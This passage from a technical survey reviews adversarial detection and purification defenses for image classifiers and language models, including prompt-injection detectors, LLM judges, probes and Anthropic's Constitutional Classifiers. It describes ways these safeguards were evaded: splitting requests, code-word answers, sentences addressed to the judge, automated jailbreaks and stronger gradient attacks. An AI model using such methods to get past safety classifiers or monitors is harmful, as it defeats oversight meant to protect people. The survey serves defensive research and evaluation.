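2. If it rejects *z*, search all images within *e*/2 of *z* for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

This classifier is robust at distance *e*/2 on the same 90% of images. Take any *x* on which the detector is robust, and any *z* within *e*/2 of it. If the detector accepts *z*, the label is right, because *z* is well within *e* of *x*. If it rejects *z*, the search is bound to find something, since *x* itself is within *e*/2 of *z* and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image *w* first. But by the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

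dist(*x*, *w*) ≤ dist(*x*, *z*) + dist(*z*, *w*) ≤ *e*/2 + *e*/2 = *e*.

So *w* is also within *e* of *x*. The detector accepted *w*, and within that distance it accepts only images that it labels correctly. The classifier therefore returns the right label, and step 3 never happens for these images.

Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits the codeword 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver gets a string such as 011 and knows there was an error. Choosing the nearer codeword corrects one flip but gives the wrong answer after two, so the code can detect up to two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's proof, a clean image corresponds to the codeword, and the attacker's changes correspond to the noise.

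The converse also holds. We can turn a classifier that is robust at distance *e*/2 into a detector that rejects an image *z* whenever some image within *e*/2 of *z* gets a different label from *z*. The detector accepts a clean image *x* on which the classifier is robust, because every image within *e*/2 of *x* has the same label. If an attacker found an image *z* within *e* of *x* that the detector accepted with a wrong label, every image within *e*/2 of *z* would have that wrong label. But the image halfway between *x* and *z* is within *e*/2 of both, so it would also have the right label, which is a contradiction.

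In this direction, the new detector is correct on clean images only as often as the old classifier was robust. If the classifier was robust on 79% of images, the detector rejects or mislabels the other 21% even when nobody has manipulated them.

### Checking published claims

Colour values in a digital image usually run from 0 to 255, so an attack limit of 8/255 means that the attacker may change each value by up to 8 steps. Tramèr imagines two papers about CIFAR-10, one claiming a classifier that is robust on 90% of images at 4/255, and the other claiming 90% at 8/255 for a system that may reject images. Most readers would doubt the first claim, because the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. The second is harder to judge because there is no comparable record for detectors. The theorem shows that the two claims are equivalent apart from computing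 time, so the second is equally doubtful.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated the robust accuracy as at least

1 − (false alarm rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary error rate).

For 12 of the 14 detectors, including feature squeezing, the claims implied a classifier more robust than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have a 20% false alarm rate, to miss at most 19% of attacks, and to have a 5% error rate on ordinary images. Those figures imply a classifier with at least 56% accuracy under attack at half the distance, where the best known classifier managed 10%. The same detector's test on digits allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker within that limit could turn one digit into another.

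Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as if they were estimates of the worst case. The detectors' inventors could object that they never claimed to stop every attack within the limit, but anyone who deploys a detector against an attacker who can adapt needs to know the worst case. The two exceptions passed because they claimed less, which doesn't show that their claims were right.

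Results for certified defences, whose robustness is proven, closely match the theorem. A certified classifier was provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

### Limits of the equivalence

Step 2 of the construction is far too slow to run on a real neural network, so a fast detector might exist even where no fast classifier does. Tramèr doubts that computing time is the obstacle. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples can already classify every attacked CIFAR-10 training image correctly but fail on new images, which suggests that they lack data. His construction needs no more data than the detector did, so a large gap between detection and classification would be surprising, but it is still possible.

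In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) studied attackers and defenders with limited computing resources, and also found detection and correction equivalent for classification. For generative tasks, they constructed an example, under cryptographic assumptions, where a defender can correct the response but cannot detect the attack. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) explain why generation is different. Two correct labels for an image must agree, so if two labels differ, at least one is wrong, while two different texts can both be good answers. They also note that Tramèr's reduction does not cover their setting, where the attacker may submit any input. We therefore can't assume that the equivalence for images holds for chatbots.

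The theorem requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr points out that the usual measure for stickers and other patches, the number of adjacent pixels they cover, violates it. The proof also assumes that the system handles one image at a time. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, adapted Tramèr's method to a defender who sees the whole batch of test images before answering, and showed that this defender may need much less training data.

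The theorem is also limited because it counts rejecting a clean image as an error, just like mislabelling it. A detector that rejects 30% of clean images and never gives a wrong answer is therefore robust on only 70%. A hospital that can send doubtful scans to a radiologist might still find such a detector useful, and the theorem does not show that one is hard to build.

Rejecting an altered image, by contrast, carries no penalty, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) argues that this hides a weakness. One detector for digits rejected under 2% of clean images and was robust on 75.5% by Tramèr's measure, with changes limited to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet for 99.3% of the images, a change of at most 0.02 was enough to make it reject. An attacker could use such changes to shut the system down. If a self-driving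 car rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, a person may have to take over.

Chen and colleagues therefore also count rejecting slightly altered images as an error. Their detector is an approximate version of Tramèr's converse. It runs a short attack on each incoming image and rejects the image if a small further change alters the label. With about 5% of correct answers on clean images lost, it was robust on 57% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 8/255, compared with 50% for rejection by confidence. Each defence was tested with attacks designed for it. The figure was still 57% when they also penalised rejecting images altered by up to a tenth of the limit. This is well below 79%, so the result also passes Tramèr's check.

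Penalizing every rejection does not by itself produce a good detector. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) trained a classifier and a rejector together with a fixed penalty for each rejection, as in Chow's rule. When Pang and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, it correctly classified 36% of the images it accepted, compared with 57% for an adversarially trained classifier that rejected low-confidence images.

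### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tests whether a detector trained on one attack recognises others. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes a simple classifier that uses 51 measurements of an image's frequencies, edges and texture, and tests it on three standard attacks and a collection of other adversarial images. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on one attack still worked well on four others, and also tests it against an attacker who knows the detector. Recognising unfamiliar attacks helps against people who reuse public tools, but it is weak evidence that a detector will withstand an attacker who designs images to evade it. Two of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke had also recognised a kind of attack they were not trained on.

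*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that adding a detector to a classifier raised its robustness under an adaptive attack from 56% of images to 83%, counting an attacked image as a success if the system either labelled it correctly or flagged it. The detector flagged 73% of attacked images overall, but the totals imply that it flagged only about 62% of those the classifier got wrong, which are the ones that matter. By Tramèr's check, 83% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier that beats the 2022 record of 79% at 4/255, before subtracting false alarms on clean images. A buyer should want to see outsiders try to break a detector with results like that.

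A proof that a detector works does not depend on the strength of the attacks used to test it. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents detectors that work with existing classifiers and rely on a bound on how fast the classifier's output can change as the image changes. If the bound holds, the detectors are certified to catch 63–80% of successful attacks within the limit on image changes on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This figure covers only attacks, so it has to be read together with the share of clean images that the detectors reject.

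Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a verifier to detect manipulated images, then attacked it directly. On CIFAR-10, with no value changed by more than 8/255, it caught 39% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate and 22% at a 1% rate. With the thresholds they had set in advance, 57% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. Two attack methods that they had not used in training did about equally well. When they limited the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any one value, 96% got past.

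By Tramèr's formula, the 57% corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 30%. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier with the same architecture on adversarial examples, and it got 54% of attacked images right at the same limit without any detector. But it got only 83% of clean images right, while the classifier with the verifier gets at least 87% right even after losing some to false alarms. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different attacks. If these figures are taken at face value and one image in 10,000 is an attack, the adversarially trained classifier is the better choice only when a successful attack does at least 2,000 times as much harm as failing to give an honest user the right answer.

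## Rejecting prompts and documents

Text detectors also compare a score with a threshold, but attackers have more freedom with text than with images because nobody checks a prompt by eye before it reaches the model. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker can therefore write anything that fits in the model's input.

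### Perplexity filters

The simplest text detector measures how predictable the wording is. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity filter rejects text whose perplexity is too high. A perplexity of 12 means that the model's next-token predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. A short burst of gibberish may barely raise the average over a long prompt, so a windowed version of the filter checks each stretch of, say, ten tokens separately.

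Jain and colleagues tested both versions on jailbreaks made by a program that searches for a string of tokens to stop the model from refusing a harmful request. The program chooses tokens for their effect, so the string is usually gibberish. The filters caught at least 99% of these prompts. They also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% with windows, which Jain and colleagues consider too many to refuse outright.

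Fluent attacks pass because the filter measures only how predictable the words are, not what they mean. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested the filter on documents planted to spoil the answers of a system that looks up information. In one collection, the planted documents had an average perplexity of 12.2, against 29.0 for the genuine ones, and the filter did barely better than chance. Rejecting unusually predictable text instead would remove some of the most reliable genuine passages. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also found that the filter works very well on unreadable strings but poorly on readable attacks. Agents routinely read code, web addresses and mathematics, which the paper warns can set off the filter.

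### Trained classifiers and judges

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text and outputs the probability that a new text is an attack. Most such classifiers are small and fast. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, for example, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters.

A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to classify a text as an attack or not. It needs no special training, but it takes about a second per text, and its results depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested Llama-3.1-8B with four differently worded prompts, each on about 10,000 texts, some harmless and some with planted instructions. With one wording, the judge caught 11% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. With another, which cast the model as a security analyst, it caught 93% with a false alarm rate of 18.9%,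 and it wrongly flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection.

The second wording has a much higher detection rate, but its alarms are weaker evidence. Its ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate is about 5, compared with 8 for the first wording and 13 for a third, which caught 46% at a false alarm rate of 3.5%. A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms has to find a new wording and test it.

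Stronger models make better judges. In a comparison in *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026), GPT-4.1-Mini missed 7% of text jailbreaks and 1% of text injections, and raised no false alarms on harmless text. The test had only about 1,000 harmless inputs, including images, so the true false alarm rate could be 0.3% or more.

Judges also follow instructions, a weakness that trained classifiers lack. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) took about 210 attacks and added a sentence addressed to the judge. The judge then missed 31 attacks that it had caught before and caught only 10 that it had missed. With the same sentence added, two trained classifiers each caught about 100 more attacks, apparently because they react to that kind of wording.

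### Probes

A probe uses the protected model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. If *h* is the list of activations at some point in the text, a linear probe computes

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The model has to compute *h* anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Only someone with access to the model's internals can build one, which rules out most customers of closed models.

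Probes tend to work better on larger models. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models using between 32 and a million labelled examples. They measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example below a random negative one. For recognising false statements, each doubling in the size of a Qwen2.5 model cut the error by about 14%. The smallest model needed 8,200 examples to get halfway from chance to its best performance, and the largest needed 240. A team can use scaling curves like these to estimate how many labelled examples a new model's probe will need, but the curves come from fixed datasets, with no attacker trying to evade the probe.

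Long prompts are harder to classify correctly. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of those in very long prompts, where a brief request hardly changes the average. Taking the highest score over any ten neighbouring tokens reduced the misses on long prompts to 3%. However, a long harmless prompt has many more stretches that could score high by accident. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but some others that relied on high-scoring tokens flagged more than 40%.

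### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented deployment of text detectors is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a set of written rules for which content to block or allow. For example, the rules block help with acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry.

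A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for each category. Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased these, wrapped some in known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results, together with a large pool of harmless conversations. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new training data without waiting to collect real attacks. The rules about permitted content are essential for avoiding needless refusals.

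The first system used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer once that estimate crossed a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, meaning a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, but none got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions. The often-quoted 0.38% increase in refusals on real traffic was measured on a later version, which was trained on rules about chemical weapons and added 23.7% to running costs. In automated tests, that version blocked over 95%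 of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

### From separate checks to a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues found two ways around the pair of classifiers. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through a harmless text and have the model reassemble them, which got past the check on the prompt. They could also have the model answer in code words, which got past a classifier that checked the answer without the prompt. The remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute because it used a larger model to check the answers.

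To compare designs fairly, Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the main classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. With that rate fixed, the better classifier is the one that lets fewer attacks through.

They then cut the cost with a cascade. A cheap classifier screens everything, and its flag sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The first classifier can therefore raise many false alarms without troubling users. It does have to catch nearly every attack, because the second classifier never checks what the first one lets through. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *e* of exchanges, the average cost is

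*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In the first cascade, *c*₁ was about a third of *c*₂ and *e* was about 10%, so the average compute per exchange was 0.43 × *c*₂, most of it for the first stage. The final version replaced the first stage with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and passed on 5.5% of exchanges. Its average was about 0.055 × *c*₂, about an eighth of the first cascade's. For the exchanges passed on, the system uses a weighted average of the probe's score and the second classifier's, which works better than either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

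The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer checks | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
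| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

People spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system. None of them found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

The reported fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, means about 3,300 fewer refusals per million requests, but the two figures come from systems that used different rules on different traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, it refused 0.073% of requests. Compared with that rebuilt version, the new design cut refusals by about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused even less. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, so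 the remaining refusals may disproportionately affect scientists and students.

The vulnerability rates are based on very few events. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The bounty programme also missed universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, which experts outside the programme found with substantial effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later reported an automated attack that got at least 92% of a set of harmful biology prompts past the deployed classifiers on three Claude models, with little loss in the quality of the answers.

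Kramár and colleagues built a different kind of cascade for Gemini. It uses a probe's score alone when that score is clearly high or low, and sends only the prompts in between, about 8%, to a judge. In their tests, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the judge alone, although the margins of error were wide. It depends on the probe's errors falling in the middle range, where the judge can correct them.

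### Unfamiliar attacks

Developers usually test a detector on examples from the same collections they used to train it. Fomin combined 18 public collections, trained probes on all but one, and tested them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC (the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text) fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912. For a small Qwen model, it fell from 0.998 to 0.829.

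Many of these collections contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can do well by recognising which collection an example came from. Fomin showed how easy this is with a classifier that identified the collection 96.6% of the time from features of the model's activations. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. Results also varied unpredictably between models. At the same threshold, a probe on Llama caught 99% of the attacks in one unfamiliar collection, while a probe on the small Qwen model caught none of them.

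Thresholds set on one source of text also transfer poorly to others. Azov and colleagues set most of the detectors in their comparison to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation examples. A perplexity filter then flagged 33% of harmless text from new sources, and one activation-based detector flagged all of it. Their own detector flagged between 0.2% and 6%, depending on the model it ran on.

Biswas tested three released classifiers, one from ProtectAI and the two versions of Prompt-Guard-2, at thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts. The classifiers missed between 1% and 14% of jailbreaks, but between 69% and 97% of harmlessly worded instructions planted in documents to change the model's behaviour, such as an instruction to reply in another language.

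Most of the missed attacks scored close to zero, well below the thresholds, so a cascade that rechecks only uncertain cases would have let them through.

Attacks that detectors miss can work about as often as those they catch. Biswas ran the planted instructions on two small Qwen models and found that, for the two larger classifiers, 38% to 44% of the missed attacks worked, compared with 37% to 46% of those caught. In the email contest described earlier, missed emails worked less often than caught ones, probably because the contestants were trying to evade the detectors, while Biswas used a fixed list of attacks. When Biswas had a model reword some of the attacks to avoid detection, the share that worked fell from 39% to between 15% and 20%.

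In a further experiment, ProtectAI's classifier gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. Meaningless padding of the same length did not lower the score, which suggests that the sensible text around the instruction made it look innocent. The Prompt-Guard classifiers gave such instructions scores near zero in both settings.

Even after Biswas reset the classifiers' thresholds to flag 1% of harmless documents, the classifiers missed at least 96% of these instructions. A judge built on a Qwen model also missed 80% at its original threshold, but it ranked most attacks as more suspicious than harmless documents, so a new threshold would help. All the documents came from one collection and had the instruction at the end, so the exact rates may not carry over to other material.

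### Weapons questions and planted instructions

Rejection suits weapons questions better than planted instructions, partly because the content itself is harmful. Detailed help with making a nerve agent is dangerous whoever asks for it, and few ordinary conversations touch on the subject. The dangerous information also has to appear in the answer in some form, so an exchange classifier has a second chance to catch it. A hijacked email agent is harder to catch this way because its output may be an ordinary-looking email.

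A novice trying to build a weapon also needs more from the model than an attacker who plants an instruction, which may need to work only once. Sharma and colleagues argue that the novice needs detailed, correct answers to many questions and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. A classifier that blocks most of the answers can therefore ruin the project even if it misses a few.

False alarms are easier to accept when the stakes are high. Refusing 0.05% of requests means 500 refusals per million. Even if only one of those stopped a real attempt to get help with weapons, the refusals would be worthwhile as long as that attempt was more than about 500 times as harmful as one wrongful refusal.

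Even a filter limited to a narrow subject can reject harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues note that requests for help with cyberattacks look much like valuable requests from people defending computers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of harmless security questions. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of the ordinary prompts and 7% of the security questions.

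A planted instruction can look exactly like a harmless one. "Send the report to accounts" may be a colleague's note to the user, part of the job the user gave the agent, or an attack. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, count text as an injection only if it asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. By that definition, a detector that reads only the document cannot always identify injections correctly, because the same words can be harmless for one user and an attack on another.

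A probe can draw on the whole conversation, including the user's request, but it may learn to detect something other than attacks. Kale and Vishwanath tested probes on six models in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for agents. The probes scored almost perfectly in the usual evaluation, but so did a simple formula that used only the text's length and its position in the conversation. The researchers then tested the probes on cases where they had removed the attack or replaced it with something harmless. The median probe still flagged 80% of cases with the attack removed and 98% of cases with a harmless notice in the same formatting. It also flagged 90% of cases with a harmless instruction meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

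Adding examples of the first two kinds to the training data reduced these rates to 17%, 11% and 33%. With a stricter threshold, which flagged 1% of normal material in training, the retrained probes caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probes. In applications that were not in the training data, the retrained probes caught 82% and the standard probes 80%.

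The effect of the remaining false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. Kale and Vishwanath assumed that a flag triggers a second check that takes one second. At the default threshold, a million pieces of incoming material would need 88 hours of checking with the standard probes and 21 hours with the retrained ones. If a flag meant rejection instead, a user whose colleagues send many such requests could lose about a third of them. This is a reason to consider cleaning a flagged document before blocking it.

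## Repairing images before classification

A purifier cleans each image before passing it to the classifier, so the user always gets an answer, though it may be wrong or delayed. A company can put a purifier in front of a classifier that it cannot retrain. A purifier and a classifier together act as a single classifier that never answers "don't know", so a buyer can compare their accuracy under attack directly with that of an adversarially trained classifier, without the factor-of-two adjustment that Tramèr's theorem requires for detectors.

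### Compression, smoothing and autoencoders

The repairs that need the least computation are ordinary image processing. JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, so an attacker's change often vanishes if it is smaller than the rounding step. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens changes that vary sharply from one pixel to the next.

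Rounding also makes attacks harder to design. Attackers usually follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. A tiny change to the image normally leaves a rounded value unchanged, so the gradient through JPEG is zero almost everywhere. Attackers get past this by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the attack. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) did this on ImageNet with a limit of 8/255, and a standard classifier behind JPEG then labelled only 0.24% of images correctly. Blurring had failed just as badly in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

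An attacker can weaken JPEG compression as a defense without knowing the exact quality setting. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) compressed images to a JPEG quality of 20 out of 100 before passing them to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Accuracy was 71% against a set of attacks that included one built to survive qualities from 60 to 95. It fell to 59% when they added an attack built to survive qualities from 10 to 95.

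An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short description, then rebuilds the image from that description. If it is trained only on clean images, it may fail to rebuild the attacker's changes. MagNet, a defence from 2017, relies on this and also rejects images that its autoencoders reproduce badly. More powerful autoencoders are not necessarily safer. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, tested a more powerful one in front of a classifier that looks for eyeglasses in photographs of faces. The system classified 99% of clean images correctly, but none of the attacked ones, probably because a network that rebuilds fine detail well also rebuilds the attack.

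### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It can produce new pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. DiffPure, the method that Nie and colleagues introduced, starts from the suspicious image instead:

1. Choose a noise level *t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost nothing but noise).
2. Mix the image with random noise up to that level.
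3. Run the diffusion model backwards from *t* to 0, removing a little noise at each step.
4. Classify the result.

If *x* is the suspicious image and ε is random noise, the mixture in step 2 is

*x*(*t*) = √α(*t*) × *x* + √(1 − α(*t*)) × ε,

where α(*t*) falls from 1 towards 0 as *t* rises. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used *t* = 0.1, where α is about 0.9. With colour values scaled to run from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while an attacker limited to 8/255 can change each value by about 0.06.

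An attack may survive noise five times as large in each colour value, because the noise is independent across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, whereas the attacker coordinates the changes. Along the attack's direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while the attack can have a total length of 3.3, so the denoiser may keep the attack as part of the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images can only move closer together as the noise increases, which is the argument for adding more noise.

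The argument for adding less comes from a bound that they prove on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. With high probability, and if the denoiser's corrections are bounded in size,

distance ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) × *C*₁ + γ × *C*₂.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the attack, *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants, and γ grows with the noise level. With no noise, the bound equals the size of the attack, because the image comes back unchanged. With a lot of noise, the bound allows almost any result. A heavily blurred image of a cat may come back as a clear image of a dog. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) calls this purification error.

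Lee and Kim (2023) found the same trade-off experimentally in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, where they varied the noise from 30 to 300 steps on a 1,000-step scale. As the noise increased, accuracy on clean images kept falling, while accuracy under attack rose until about 200 steps and then fell.

### How DiffPure's figures fell

In 2022 DiffPure appeared to beat adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with an attack limit of 8/255, it got 89.02% of clean images and 70.64% of attacked images right. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same size that used no extra data got 65.24% of attacked images right. DiffPure also coped better with unfamiliar attacks. Against an attack that shifts pixels slightly, it got 55% of images right, compared with 4.8% for a classifier trained only on attacks that recolour pixels.

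Later researchers attacked the same defence more effectively. Lee and Kim computed gradients through a shortened version of the purifier and averaged them over 20 random runs. *ADBM* (2024) used the full gradient and averaged it over many runs. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues concentrated the attack on the runs most likely to fail together. The table gives the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the larger of Nie and colleagues' two main classifiers, which had scored slightly higher.

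| Test of DiffPure, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | 51.13% |
| *ADBM* | 45.83% |
| Wang and colleagues, average run | 42.54% |
| Wang and colleagues, right in all ten runs | 22.66% |

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, fixed errors in the attack software and reported accuracy below 17.19% in a test that ran the purifier several times. They cut accuracy to about 0% with smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, even when the system took a majority vote over several purified copies. They offer this attack as an alternative to those that limit how much each pixel can change, so the 0% figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

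### Why the defence looked stronger than it was

DiffPure runs its network many times for each image. An attacker who computes the exact gradient in the ordinary way has to store the intermediate results of every run, which takes more memory than most graphics processors have. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which uses little memory because it recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, but numerical errors can make that gradient inaccurate. When Lee and Kim changed only how the attack computed the gradient, DiffPure's accuracy with the smaller classifier fell from 74% to 47%.

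Tests of some other purifiers had used a cruder shortcut, computing the gradient as though the purifier left the image unchanged. When the gradients were computed through the purifier instead, accuracy under attack fell from 76% to 24% for GDMP, a diffusion method, and from 47% to 0% for DISCO, a denoiser that doesn't use diffusion.

Randomness hides the gradient in another way. Each run of the purifier adds different noise, so a change that fools one run may not fool the next. The usual remedy is to average over *N* runs:

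average gradient = (1/*N*) × Σ ∇*L*ᵢ,

where *L*ᵢ is the classifier's error after run *i* and ∇*L*ᵢ is its gradient. This works if most runs share a weakness. Wang and colleagues found that many do not, so their gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. Their attack estimates which runs are vulnerable to the same change and gives those more weight. In their tests it left DiffPure with 43% accuracy, compared with 53% for the ordinary averaged attack.

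Most early evaluations also purified the final attacked image only once. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets fresh noise each time. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. For 46% of the images that Wang and colleagues attacked, DiffPure failed on some runs and not on others. A login system can lock an account after a few failures, but Kassis and colleagues point out that someone trying to get past a spam filter can often try as many times as they like.

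Some errors were ordinary software faults. Kassis and colleagues found problems in every earlier program for computing exact gradients through these purifiers. In some, rounding probably made the denoiser run at slightly different noise levels when the program worked backwards. Others left out the gradient through the guidance, a signal that some purifiers use to keep the result close to the input. *TARO* (2026) describes a similar problem with purifiers that optimise the image during purification. With the default settings of common software, the program drops part of the gradient without warning, so a test can appear to use a fully informed attacker when it doesn't.

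Better gradients help the attacker partly because the purifier is itself a neural network rather than a fixed cleaning step. Kassis and colleagues argue that a gradient attack steers the diffusion model into producing images that the classifier will misclassify.

### Checking a purifier's published figure

An evaluator can hold the purifier's random noise constant, give the attacker the same noise, and measure how far accuracy falls. Liu and Wei (2025) did this in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* for a DiffPure-style purifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy was 71.9% under a simple attack with changing noise, 59.3% when the attacker averaged over runs, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. Attacks built for one set of noise values worked poorly on another, leaving 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

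By contrast, *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reported an earlier test in which DiffPure with fixed noise kept 76% of its original robustness, and concluded that most of the protection came from the denoiser. But accuracy with random noise was 88% in that test, far above what Lee and Kim found, so the attack was probably too weak to show the difference. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) supports the later result, because the purifiers it tested lost most of their robustness only when the attacker knew every random value.

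The average-run figure is the better forecast if attackers don't know the noise and each gets one attempt. The case for using it is weaker if they can retry, and disappears if the operator fixes the noise so that the same image always gets the same label and an attacker learns the setting. The robustness that comes from hidden noise also shrinks as attacks improve, so a buyer who needs protection for several years should give it less weight.

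Other signs of an unreliable accuracy figure are easier to spot. One is accuracy that rises when the attacker may make larger changes. Another is a purifier that does better against an attack through its full gradient than against one that uses a rough substitute. If adding more steps or averaged runs still lowers accuracy, the test stopped too early. But a plateau doesn't prove that the figure is reliable. *ADBM* reports that extra steps and runs in its attack stopped lowering accuracy at 45.83%, and Wang and colleagues then lowered it further with a different attack. They also advise running the purifier at least as many times as an attacker could resubmit the image. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to compute exact gradients within ordinary memory limits, so computing demands are becoming a weaker reason to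 skip such tests.

### What remains without hidden noise

The 23.7% that survived fixed noise still needs explaining, since an undefended classifier usually gets almost nothing right at that limit. Liu and Wei found that purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals, so a return towards the originals doesn't explain the result. On CIFAR-10, the distance grew from about 1.1 to about 3.6.

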